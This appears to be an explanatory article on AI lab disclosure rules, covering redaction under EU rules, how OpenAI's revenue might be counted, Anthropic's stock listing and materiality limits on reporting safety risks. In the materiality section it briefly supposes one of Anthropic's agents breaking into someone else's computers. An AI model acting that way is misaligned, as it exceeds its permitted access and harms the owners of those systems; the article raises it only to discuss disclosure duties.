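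Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Avoiding embarrassment is not a permitted reason, but enforcing that limit will depend on whether officials ask for the full version.

The European Commission has its own powers to demand information from the labs, and it may soon use them in formal investigations.

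### What a listing reveals

Conflicting reports of OpenAI's revenue show how little a private company has to explain. In September 2026 many news outlets reported that it was taking in $70 billion a year, but in October Axios reported that the true figure was about $20 billion lower. Sources said someone had adjusted the higher number to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does.

Suppose a customer pays $100 to use a model through a cloud company, which keeps $30. The lab can report $100 of revenue and a $30 cost, or $70 of revenue. Its profit is the same either way, but the first method makes its revenue look 43% larger. Accounting rules generally require the lab to report the full amount if it controls the service before the customer gets it, and only its own share if it acts as the cloud company's agent. A listed company has to explain its choice, and its auditor has to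 check it.

An annualised figure is usually one recent month's sales multiplied by 12. OpenAI's $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter was an average of $3.3 billion a month. The lower annualised figure implies about $4.2 billion a month, which is plausible for the end of a quarter of fast growth. The higher one implies $5.8 billion. OpenAI is not allowed to deceive the people who buy its shares, but it has no general duty to tell the public how a figure in the press was calculated.

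Anthropic's listing made its compute contracts and its founders' voting power public. A listed company may still black out contract terms that it normally keeps private and that are not material, meaning roughly that a reasonable investor would not consider them important. Much of the debt behind data centres also remains hard to trace, because other companies owe it.

Materiality also limits what investors learn about safety. A listed company must report a hack of its own systems within four business days of deciding that the hack is material. If one of Anthropic's agents broke into someone else's computers, that rule would not apply, and Anthropic would have to tell investors only if another rule did, for example because the likely lawsuits made an earlier statement misleading.

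Suppose a lab worth $1 trillion believes its next model has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage to the world is:

$10 trillion ÷ 10,000 = $1 billion

Shareholders can't lose more than the whole company, so their expected loss is at most:

$1 trillion ÷ 10,000 = $100 million

That is 0.01% of the company's value. American courts weigh the size of a possible loss as well as its probability, so a risk that could destroy the company might still be material. But companies often meet their duty to disclose such risks with a general warning that their models could cause serious harm. Investors would then know about the danger, but would not necessarily see the test results behind the estimate of one in 10,000.
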